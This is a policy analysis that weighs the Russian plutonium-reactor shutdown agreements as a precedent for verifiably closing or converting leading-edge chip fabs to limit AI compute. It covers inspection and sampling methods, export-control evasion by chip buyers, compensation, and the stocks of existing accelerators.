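An inspector in a working fab might learn the chipmaker's most valuable secrets, which are its recipes, the machine settings behind a good yield. The inspector might also learn customers' secrets from the masks and wafers, as well as how fast the plant runs and how many wafers it scraps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes checking a working fab's output by examining chip designs or taking finished chips apart, and either method exposes customers' designs.

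To protect trade secrets, the owner of a closed fab can remove the masks, erase the recipes from the machines and destroy the remaining wafers before inspectors arrive. This would not weaken the inspection, because inspectors only have to establish that certain machines are idle or absent. Russia likewise seems to have been more willing to admit monitors to shut reactors than to running ones. The owner would surely keep copies of the recipes, so inspectors should not count erasing them as a barrier to restarting.

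A closed fab would still hold some secrets, because the mix of machines and their layout could help a rival work out the order of the production steps. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem with "managed access", which lets a plant's owner cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer screens. In a fab, workers could cover everything except the serial plates and seals, and inspectors could choose a few machines at random to uncover. The inspectors would need a full list only of the lithography machines, because the rest of the line cannot make chips without them. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* says that no single TSMC employee knows the whole process, which suggests that an outsider would learn little from a short visit.

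The inspectors could also use a simple particle counter to detect the dust in a cleanroom whose fans are off. Dusty air would be strong evidence that no one was making advanced chips there, though not complete proof, because modern machines and wafer carriers have their own clean enclosures. The reading would reveal nothing about how the owner used to make chips.

Removing the scanners would protect the owner's secrets best, because inspectors would then rarely need to enter the fab. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants for up to 13 years. Scher and colleagues note that the inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray them, but could not go into the plant. Similar checks at a fab's gate would be a poor way to stop someone from taking out a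 carrier of wafers, but an EUV scanner is far too bulky to bring back unnoticed. Once the wafers and scanners were gone, inspectors could therefore watch for a restart from outside the gate.

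## Checking that a converted fab makes only permitted chips

No inspector has yet had to judge what a converted fab makes under an arms-control agreement, so the evidence comes from engineering reasoning, sampling theory, the work of companies that take chips apart, and American attempts to control what fabs make for particular customers. The calculations below show how well a check would work under stated assumptions, but not whether an operator could evade it.

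### Forms of conversion

The least disruptive conversion would leave the production line alone and change only the designs it prints, for example from AI accelerators to phone or car chips. Barnett and colleagues include "only manufacturing authorized chip designs" among the rules that fab inspections could verify. But an owner could easily reverse this conversion. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how SMIC makes both Huawei's phone processors and its Ascend AI accelerators with 7nm-class processes. Phone processors got most of the capacity because smaller chips made better business sense, and the split could change quickly. To switch back, the owner would need a set of masks and the four to six months that a paused fab takes to deliver finished accelerators.

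A restriction to older processes would last longer, provided inspectors removed the fab's EUV scanners. But the permitted process would have to be quite old, because SMIC makes 7nm-class chips without EUV, and the first AI chip from the American company Groq used a 14nm process. A fab limited to processes older than 28nm, the cutoff in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, could make many car chips but no modern phone processor.

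Negotiators could also leave the fab as it is and ban the use of its dies with the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that most accelerators need. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that memory supply would limit China's accelerator output more than SMIC's capacity would. They work for a research firm that favours tighter export controls, and their figures are estimates.

Their account also shows how stockpiles can weaken such a ban. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC and drew on this "die bank" through 2024 and 2025. Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in the month between when the US announced its controls and when it began enforcing them.

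| Form of conversion | What prevents accelerator production | Time to first accelerators if the owner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Same line, permitted designs only | The choice of masks | 4 to 6 months |
| Older process only | Missing scanners | Probably a year or more |
| No advanced memory or packaging | Missing parts from other plants | 1 to 2 months if the owner has stockpiled dies and memory |

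### Why this is harder than checking a closure

Inspectors at a closed fab can look for missing scanners, an electricity meter that has stopped and dusty air. These signs don't appear at a fab that has only changed its designs, because an accelerator wafer needs much the same machines, power, gases and time as a phone wafer. A converted reactor would have been easier to check because its fuel would have stayed in the core for months, whereas a fab can change designs from one carrier of wafers to the next.

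Scher and colleagues write that phone chips and AI chips are "easily differentiated", because accelerators have a lot of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. However, they concede in their notes on definitions that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. An inspector could easily tell today's phone processors from today's accelerators, but an owner who wanted to cheat could order a chip that falls between the two. Inspectors inside the fab also can't use the memory to identify accelerators, because a packaging plant adds it later.

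### What customers' declarations missed

American export controls are the closest real test of a product check. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why fabs often could not tell whether a customer's chip exceeded the performance limits. Contracts could forbid a fab to analyse the design file, and judging a chip's performance from that file is difficult anyway. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors, the threshold meant to raise suspicion, and then have another company package it into a forbidden product.

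Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million dies for its Ascend accelerators, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. Epoch AI estimates that each logic die in the Ascend 910C has an area of about 665 square millimetres. Around 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so 2 million would have filled at least 25,000 wafers.

*TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, from DIGITIMES, reports that the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B in 2024 and found parts that TSMC had made, and that TSMC notified the US government of a possible breach. Examining the chip revealed what the paperwork had not shown, but only after Huawei had the dies. TSMC also seems to have been deceived, whereas a treaty inspector might face a fab that was helping to cheat.

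In January 2025 BIS began presuming that advanced logic chips were controlled AI chips unless the fab or packaging company could show otherwise. It wanted to rely on facts that companies could verify, namely the process used, which a fab knows immediately, and the transistor count, which the fab can confirm with the packaging company. BIS also named 33 chip designers and 24 packaging companies that it trusted.

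For other designers' chips, the packager could attest that the whole package had fewer than 30 billion transistors, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains. The limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory was to be 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the business association EACCNY.

The US government soon found these attestations inadequate. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the ways to overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the government sharply cut back the fast track for approved packagers to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in third countries.

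Fabs can no longer assume that a customer's specifications are true. As a result, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, putting phone, television and car chips at risk (Morales 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). A converted fab could face the same problem if it had to prove that each chip was permitted before shipping it.

### Masks, wafers and dies

Inspectors could start with a register of masks. A leading-edge design needs 80 to 90 masks, so a fab making 50 designs would have about 4,000 to 4,500, few enough to examine individually. A large accelerator die fills almost a whole mask, but eight phone processors of 100 square millimetres each could fit in the same space. A blurred photograph of a mask would therefore show the size of the dies without revealing their circuits.

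A mask is a glass plate about 15 centimetres square, so someone could carry an unregistered one into the fab in a briefcase. To catch this, each scanner would need a sealed device that recorded every mask the scanner loaded. ASML would probably have to help install these devices.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chipmakers also report production volumes, chip specifications and sales to an international registry. The inspectors would need to verify those reports. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests detecting under-reported output with instruments on the machines, checks on the fab's purchases, and continuous monitoring of what leaves the site.

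Counting exposures alone would not be precise enough. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, a fab starting 20,000 wafers a month makes 400,000 exposures. Another 200 secret wafers would add 4,000, or 1 percent. Fabs routinely strip and re-expose wafers when a pattern is out of place, and this rework could hide the difference. Identifying individual wafers would be better. Each has an engraved number that a camera at the scanner could record, so inspectors could check what later happened to that wafer.

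Inspectors could examine a few dies to confirm that they match the registered designs. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments might evaluate each other's chip designs and test the finished chips. TechInsights (2025) says it has analysed the Ascend 910B and 910C, so companies already have the necessary skills. A full examination involves stripping the die layer by layer under an electron microscope, which destroys the die and exposes its design.

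Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an infrared camera can often image a chip's main circuit blocks from the back of the die without damaging it. This will be harder with chips made on Intel's 18A and TSMC's A16 processes, which put metal power wiring on the back. An information barrier like the one proposed for Russian plutonium could keep the design secret by comparing the image with a registered one and showing only whether they match. Specialists would still have to check first that the registered design was permitted.

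### Accounts at packaging plants

Inspectors could also count chips at packaging plants by comparing the dies and memory stacks that enter each plant with the packages that leave it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for frontier accelerators, so there are few plants to monitor.

These accounts would be most useful against large-scale cheating. Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million memory stacks were enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C accelerators, or about eight each. A secret programme to make a million such accelerators would need 8 million stacks, but one to make 50,000 would need only 400,000, about 3 percent of the 13 million. Ordinary errors in the accounts might hide that many.

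Balanced accounts could also mislead inspectors. Patel and colleagues allege that some companies supplied China with non-functional chips that carried high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant's records of such a shipment could look normal even if the buyer wanted only the memory. Inspectors would therefore have to test some of the packages to see whether they worked.

A determined country may also develop its own supply of high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, uses the company's custom memory. The restriction doesn't affect AI chips that use no high-bandwidth memory. Groq's first chip, for example, kept its data in memory on the die, although running a large language model took hundreds of the chips.

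### Designing around the limit

Any numerical limit encourages designers to stay just below it. An agreement that banned dies larger than 500 square millimetres would forbid the Ascend 910C, which has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, but allow the newer Ascend 950, which has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve its yield, so using smaller dies to get under the limit could also make production easier.

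Splitting a large die into smaller ones can improve yield. In a simple model where fatal defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. A 70 percent yield for 800-square-millimetre dies implies about 0.045 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 96 percent of 100-square-millimetre dies would work. The wafer would provide over a third more working silicon, though connecting eight small dies would use some of their area and power and make packaging harder.

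BIS counts transistors across the whole package so that designers can't evade the limit by splitting a chip into smaller dies. But a limit low enough to catch Nvidia's H100 accelerator, which has 80 billion transistors, would also catch permitted products such as Apple's M3 Max laptop processor, which has 92 billion. Designers could also divide the work among several packages on one circuit board, though the connections would be slower. Scher and colleagues avoid both problems by limiting the total computing power of a cluster, but inspectors can measure that only at a data centre.

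A list of permitted designs would be harder to evade than a size or transistor limit, because any unregistered die would break the rules, however small. Specialists would make the difficult judgements at registration, when they could study the design at length. They would have to decide whether to permit gaming graphics chips, which can run AI models and which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

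Registration would have to cover the finished package as well as the die. Huawei sells the same Ascend 950 compute die in two products, one of which has more than twice the memory bandwidth of the other. Specialists would also have to look for circuits that the owner could switch on after inspection.

### How a diversion could escape the sample

Consider an illustrative fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and secretly uses 1 percent of them for accelerators. With 60 dies on a wafer and a 70 percent yield, it makes

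20,000 × 0.01 × 60 × 0.70 = 8,400 undeclared dies a month.

The 200 diverted wafers would fit into eight standard carriers. If each accelerator needed one die, a year of diversion at this rate would supply about 100,000 accelerators, enough for the larger of the two training runs Barnett describes.

As with the plutonium containers, n random checks find at least one forbidden wafer with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the forbidden share. For f = 1 percent and n = 300, that is

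1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

Checking 1.5 percent of the fab's output each month would therefore be enough to catch this diversion quickly if inspectors recognised every forbidden wafer they saw. If they recognised only 80 percent, they would need to check about 375 wafers. They should photograph the whole wafer instead of one die, because a scanner can print different designs on different parts of it.

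A patient operator could lower the risk of detection by diverting only 0.1 percent of the wafers, which would yield 840 dies a month. With 300 checks a month, the chance of catching the diversion would be only 26 percent in any one month. It would rise to 97 percent over a year, but by then the operator could have made about 10,000 dies. Catching the diversion within a month with 95 percent probability would take about 3,000 checks.

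*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits from fabs to data centres would probably be enough to catch the diversion of AI chips, because a frontier training run needs so many of them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random inspections of production lines for unregistered AI chips. The arithmetic supports these proposals only if the forbidden wafers can end up in the sample, and an operator who knows which ones they are will try to keep them out. The table shows how this affects 300 checks in the 1 percent example.

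| Diverted wafers the inspectors could select | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| All 200 | 95 percent |
| 100 | 78 percent |
| 20 | 26 percent |
| None | 0 |

In the last case, checking every wafer offered for inspection would not help. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses a similar formula for inspecting chips in data centres, and the plan depends on inspectors knowing which chips each owner has. Otherwise, an owner could secretly acquire and use other chips.

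At a fab, inspectors could draw the sample from the wafer numbers recorded at the scanners instead of from the finished wafers the operator shows them. Every advanced wafer has to pass through a scanner, so the list would include the diverted ones as long as every scanner had a working camera. Inspectors would pick 300 numbers at random and ask to see those wafers, wherever they were. The sample would again have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 200 diverted wafers, and failure to show inspectors any wafer they asked for would be grounds for an investigation.

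The operator could most easily explain a missing wafer by saying it had broken or failed a test. Fabs scrap some wafers in normal production, so losing 200 out of 20,000 a month might not look suspicious. Inspectors would need the operator to keep every scrapped wafer, including the pieces of broken ones, until they had checked it against the list and watched it being destroyed.

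## Whether the precedent carries over: demand, ownership and compensation

Russia's military had no use for the plutonium from its last production reactors by the time they closed, but chipmakers cannot build fabs fast enough to meet demand. We can judge how much this difference matters from historical comparison, company accounts and estimates of what chip shortages cost. The accounts are good evidence of what fabs earn now, but no one has data on a deliberate worldwide closure.

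No published work appears to use these reactors as a precedent for closing chip fabs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* comes closest to the question of fabs. It covers nonproliferation treaties, American and Russian limits on missiles, and nuclear test bans, but not the PPRA, and it is mainly about checking how data centres use their chips.

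### The case for the precedent

Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, found that the strongest widely used verification system for each of the three kinds of treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker predecessors had failed. Before 1991, Iraq was able to run a secret weapons programme in buildings next to sites that IAEA inspectors were visiting, because the inspectors' job was only to check what Iraq had declared. Governments then gave the agency much wider powers.

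Baker concludes from this history that an inspection system can start incomplete if its powers are easy to extend. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker also recommends developing secret-protecting inspection methods before governments are ready to sign an agreement. The PPRA supports this advice, because its monitors had to confirm the make-up of plutonium that Russia classified and had still not started three years after the agreement was signed. Engineers could develop seals for fab equipment and a register of scanners now, even if no government intends to use them soon.

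Baker notes that the supply chain for high-end chips is far more concentrated than the one for uranium, which helps the case for verifying fab closures. But he also notes that governments negotiated nuclear inspections after seeing what the weapons could do, whereas some of the dangers of AI were still speculative when he wrote in 2023. He therefore expected states to accept only less burdensome checks for AI, though he thought this might change as the risks became more pressing.

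The reactors at Seversk and Zheleznogorsk had no hard line between peaceful and military use. The same fissions heated the cities and made the plutonium, and the fuel needed reprocessing because it corroded. In this respect a production reactor is more like a fab than an ordinary nuclear power station is, which answers a common objection to nuclear comparisons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear controls work because there is a hard line between the two uses, because a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing its fuel. They find no such line in AI.

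### The case against nuclear comparisons

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the most direct case that the comparison misleads policymakers. It argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and depends on no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. It also argues that AI's strategic value rises gradually, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

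The argument about inputs is weaker for fabs than for AI as a whole. The commentary treats nuclear materials as scarce minerals, but many countries have uranium, and plutonium comes from reactors that a determined state can build itself. No state can currently build a leading-edge fab alone. The commentary describes the dominance of TSMC and ASML as temporary and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up. If that is right, a closure agreement based on ASML's monopoly would become harder to verify over time. The commentary also argues that export controls delay the spread of a technology but do not stop it.

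The value of a chip stockpile grows gradually with its size, which makes inspection easier, because a few hundred missing chips matter much less than enough missing plutonium for a bomb. But it also means that a government never has enough chips. By the mid-1990s Russia had so much plutonium that another tonne was no use to its military, while another hundred thousand accelerators would still be useful to any country with a million.

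Private ownership and the speed at which AI spreads are further objections. Klyman and Piliero note that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. They prefer rules on how states and companies behave, such as a promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations, but concede that governments can control computing power because so few countries make the chips. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) warns that treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads as easily as software. That is a good reason to doubt a treaty on finished models, but a new fab takes two to four years to build, which leaves time to negotiate a treaty on fabs.

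A Chinese article, *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), also criticizes the comparison, calling the nuclear analogy a trap in its title. It traces the idea of nuclear-style controls on AI from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who called in 2023 for an AI agency like the IAEA.

Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also informative. On that view, the important question is which parts of the reactor case depended on conditions that the fabs do not share.

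### Demand for plutonium and for accelerators

The United States had shut all its production reactors by 1989. Russia's defence ministry stopped paying for new plutonium in October 1994, so ending production did not deprive the Russian military of anything it wanted. Perry cites an estimate that by April 1995 the organisations running Russia's last three reactors received 20 percent less than the reactors cost to operate.

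Accelerators are among the most sought-after goods of 2026. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's stock-exchange filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

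TSMC, which makes most of these chips, had record revenue of $46.71 billion in the third quarter (Business Standard, *TSMC Q3 revenue surges 50% to $46.71 billion, beats market forecast*, 2026). Processes of 5nm and newer brought in 69 percent of its wafer revenue (Yicai, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026). TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that supply was still far short of demand and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

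TSMC already plans to start 270,000 wafers a month at 2nm and 3nm by the end of 2026, and it expects 2nm output to double in 2027. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, it has nearly 25 construction projects under way and over the next few years will build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. It is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment this year.

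High demand makes cheating more profitable as well as agreement less likely. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. If a wafer holds 65 dies of that size and 70 percent of them work, it could supply

65 × 0.70 × $31,000 ≈ $1.4 million

worth of accelerators, including the memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit. One carrier of 25 wafers would be worth about $35 million, and a ban would probably raise the price. Nobody at Seversk could have earned anything like that from the Russian military by hiding a few kilograms of plutonium after 1994, although a foreign buyer might have paid well.

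Demand can also fall because governments change their minds. In 1987 the superpowers gave up missiles that their armed forces still wanted, because both governments thought they would be safer without them. Fear of AI could similarly reduce demand for accelerators, but it would have to overcome strong commercial and military interests. The reactor closures are weak evidence that it could overcome them. Russia first promised to close the reactors while its military was still paying for the plutonium, but the 1994 agreement never took effect, and the binding agreements of 1997 and 2003 came after the payments had stopped. Even after military demand ended, the last reactor ran for more than 15 years.

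### Two owners or many

The reactors belonged to the two governments that signed the PPRA. Each could keep its reactors shut without buying out shareholders or getting permission from a third country.

An agreement on fabs would need many more parties than the US-Russian reactor agreement, because most fab owners are Taiwanese or South Korean companies and the essential machines come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. A government can ban a private plant from operating, but the owner may sue. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, although courts do not treat every ban as a taking.

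Private ownership has not prevented international inspections. Baker notes that nuclear safeguards apply to many private energy companies. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, so the nuclear-weapon states offered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants, which reportedly was critical in easing the worry. Taiwan and South Korea would have much more to lose, because closing their fabs would eliminate their most valuable industry. Many Taiwanese also believe that TSMC's importance gives other countries a reason to defend the island, so Taiwan would want security guarantees as well as money.

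TSMC would be a difficult party to negotiate with. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources see the company asserting its bargaining power more and more openly. In talks about working with Terafab, the plant that SpaceX and Tesla plan in Texas, Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared factory.

Many countries would have to agree to a closure, but several of them could then obstruct a restart. A TSMC fab that restarted against the wishes of the Dutch, Japanese and American governments would soon lose access to parts and service. Minatom, by contrast, could have restarted a reactor with Russian fuel and Russian engineers.

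No government appears to have proposed closing leading-edge fabs. The proposals come from researchers and campaigners. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft agreement does not yet exist. Governments are instead subsidizing new fabs. By January 2025 the US Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 chip plants, according to the Congressional Research Service, and about 59 percent of the money was for plants that would make leading-edge processors. Congress later raised the tax credit for investment in chipmaking from 25 to 35 percent.

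The US government also negotiated a 9.9 percent stake in Intel in August 2025. It may buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51 percent. Intel's chief financial officer said the deal was meant to deter the company from selling the business. Closing American fabs would therefore mean reversing current policy and writing off some of the government's investment.

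### Heat and chips

A coal boiler can replace a reactor's heat because hot water is the same whatever warms it, and no single company controls the technology.

If every leading-edge fab closed, no other kind of plant could make the same chips, and the damage would extend well beyond AI. Yicai reports that smartphones brought in 21 percent of TSMC's third-quarter revenue and high-performance computing 68 percent. High-performance computing includes the processors in ordinary servers and computers as well as AI accelerators. Older fabs could make simpler substitutes, but these chips would be slower and use more power, and designers would need years to adapt their products.

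The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 shows how a lack of chips can cause losses in other industries. When the pandemic began, carmakers cancelled chip orders, and fabs sold the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. Demand for cars then recovered faster than carmakers could regain that capacity. In September 2021 the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cut vehicle production by 7.7 million that year and cost carmakers $210 billion in revenue. That is about $27,000 per vehicle, while the chips in a typical car cost around $500. The US Commerce Department estimated that the shortage cost the American economy $240 billion in 2021, or about 1 percent of GDP.

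Most of the chips that carmakers could not get were made with older processes, and a closure limited to leading-edge fabs would leave those production lines open. The shortage is therefore good evidence that lack of a cheap part can stop production of an expensive product, but weak evidence of what a leading-edge closure would cost. It also suggests that negotiators should protect the older fabs, because companies that lost access to advanced chips would compete with carmakers for those fabs' capacity.

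Estimates for a stoppage in Taiwan come closer to the cost of closing fabs. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group calculated that losing Taiwan's contract chipmakers for a year would cost electronics companies worldwide about $490 billion in revenue. If the loss were permanent, replacing the capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. The association was lobbying for subsidies at the time and had reason to estimate high, but the industry has grown so much since then that both figures are probably too low for 2026. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output. That figure includes sanctions and disrupted trade, so it overstates what a peaceful closure would cost.

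Closing the fabs would do much more economic damage than losing the reactors' heat, but the damage would come more slowly and threaten fewer lives at first. A city without heating in a Siberian winter is in danger within hours, whereas a country that can buy no new processors can keep its existing phones and servers running for years, although repairs become harder and data centres cannot expand. Governments could also stockpile chips for hospitals, telephone networks and power grids beforehand.

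### Who would pay

The United States paid for replacement heat and power in Siberia, but it did not compensate Minatom for the plutonium, which had no buyer, or pay to retrain the workers. The same principle applied to fabs would mean paying for new sources of ordinary chips but not for lost sales of accelerators. TSMC's shareholders would be unlikely to accept that, because much of the company's value comes from those sales.

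TSMC's market value is about $2.1 trillion, according to Reuters, as cited in *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아* (권, 2026). The table compares this and other sums with what the United States committed to the Siberian plants, without adjusting for inflation.

| Item | Amount | Compared with the Siberian plants |
|---|---|---|
| American commitment to the Siberian plants | $926 million | 1 |
| US awards for building chip plants, by January 2025 | $30.7 billion | 33 times |
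| TSMC's yearly revenue from 5nm and newer processes, at the latest quarterly rate | About $130 billion | 140 times |
| Replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers, 2021 estimate | $350 billion | 380 times |
| Market value of TSMC | About $2.1 trillion | 2,300 times |

TSMC earns $926 million in operating profit about every three days, at the 58.7 percent operating margin that Yicai reports. Market value is a poor guide to fair compensation, because the share price would fall as soon as investors expected a closure. Governments would also face claims from suppliers and from customers such as Nvidia, and Samsung and Intel would expect the same treatment as TSMC.

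The United States and China would be the most likely to pay, because the draft agreement depends on them and they have the largest economies. They could share the cost with other members according to national income, or tax the data centres that kept running, whose existing accelerators would become more valuable. A group of rich countries convinced of the danger could afford this, but it would cost far too much to fund as one line in an energy department's budget, which is how the US and Russian governments arranged the Siberian programme.

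### Whether replacement has to come first

Russia insisted on having replacement heat sources before it closed the reactors. Between the missed deadline of 2000 and their final shutdown, the reactors made roughly 9 to 10 tonnes of plutonium, a modest addition to a stock of about 128 tonnes. A similar delay in closing chip fabs would be far more damaging, because each year's production of accelerator chips is large compared with all previous production.

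Suppose accelerator output doubles every year, which is close to the recent growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If C accelerators have been made so far, the next three years would add C, 2C and 4C. Waiting three years for replacement fabs would therefore bring the total to 8C, eight times as many as an immediate halt would leave.

Closing all the fabs at once would avoid this but would also cut off the supply of chips for phones, computers and servers. A compromise would be to stop accelerator production immediately, let the fabs continue making other chips, and close them only as replacements became available. The fabs would then spend years as converted plants, which are much harder to check than closed ones. Negotiators would have to weigh the harm from a sudden shortage against the risk of diversion during those years.

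A temporary arrangement can also become permanent. Perry reports that American officials worried that converting the reactors might remove the urgency of building the replacement plants and so delay them. An owner whose fab still earned money from phone chips would have a similar reason to postpone closing it.

### The stocks left behind

Closing the fabs would leave all existing accelerators in place, just as closing the reactors left Russia with the plutonium it had already produced. Plutonium ages slowly. In 2006 JASON, a group that advises the US government on science, concluded that most types of plutonium core in American weapons would last at least 100 years.

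Accelerators wear out much sooner. Meta reported that during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, 148 processor faults and 72 memory faults interrupted the work. At that rate, there would be about 9 faults a year for every 100 accelerators. If every fault destroyed an accelerator, half would be gone after roughly seven years. Technicians can fix many faults by restarting or repairing the machine, so the stock would probably shrink more slowly, especially if owners ran their accelerators less hard and reused parts from broken ones.

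Owners usually replace accelerators before they fail because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A production halt would remove that reason, so existing chips would stay in service longer. Better software would also make them more useful. If every year the computing needed for a given result halved and 9 percent of the chips failed, the remaining chips could still do about 80 percent more work each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well as hardware.

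The stock of accelerators is already very large. Assuming $50,000 of revenue per accelerator, including networking equipment, Nvidia's data-centre sales in its latest quarter represent about 2 million accelerators. That is enough for 20 training runs of 100,000 accelerators each. A halt in production would limit how many more runs companies could carry out at once, but it would not stop the next run.

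Checking this stock would also differ from checking plutonium, which can stay in sealed containers. Accelerators earn money only when they are running, and they are spread across data centres owned by many companies. The draft agreement would therefore have governments find the existing chips, gather them into monitored sites and check what they were computing. It would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

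A freeze would also affect rivals unequally. In 1997 both the United States and Russia had more plutonium than they wanted, so neither lost much by giving up new production. If the fabs closed now, the country with the most accelerators would keep its advantage. Nvidia's revenue forecast for the current quarter assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer, so the American lead in hardware is probably growing. Chinese negotiators could reasonably object to making that lead permanent.

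The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A fab agreement would therefore probably have to limit the use of existing chips on both sides, or let the country with fewer chips catch up before production stopped. The US and Russia did not face this problem when they negotiated the reactor agreement.
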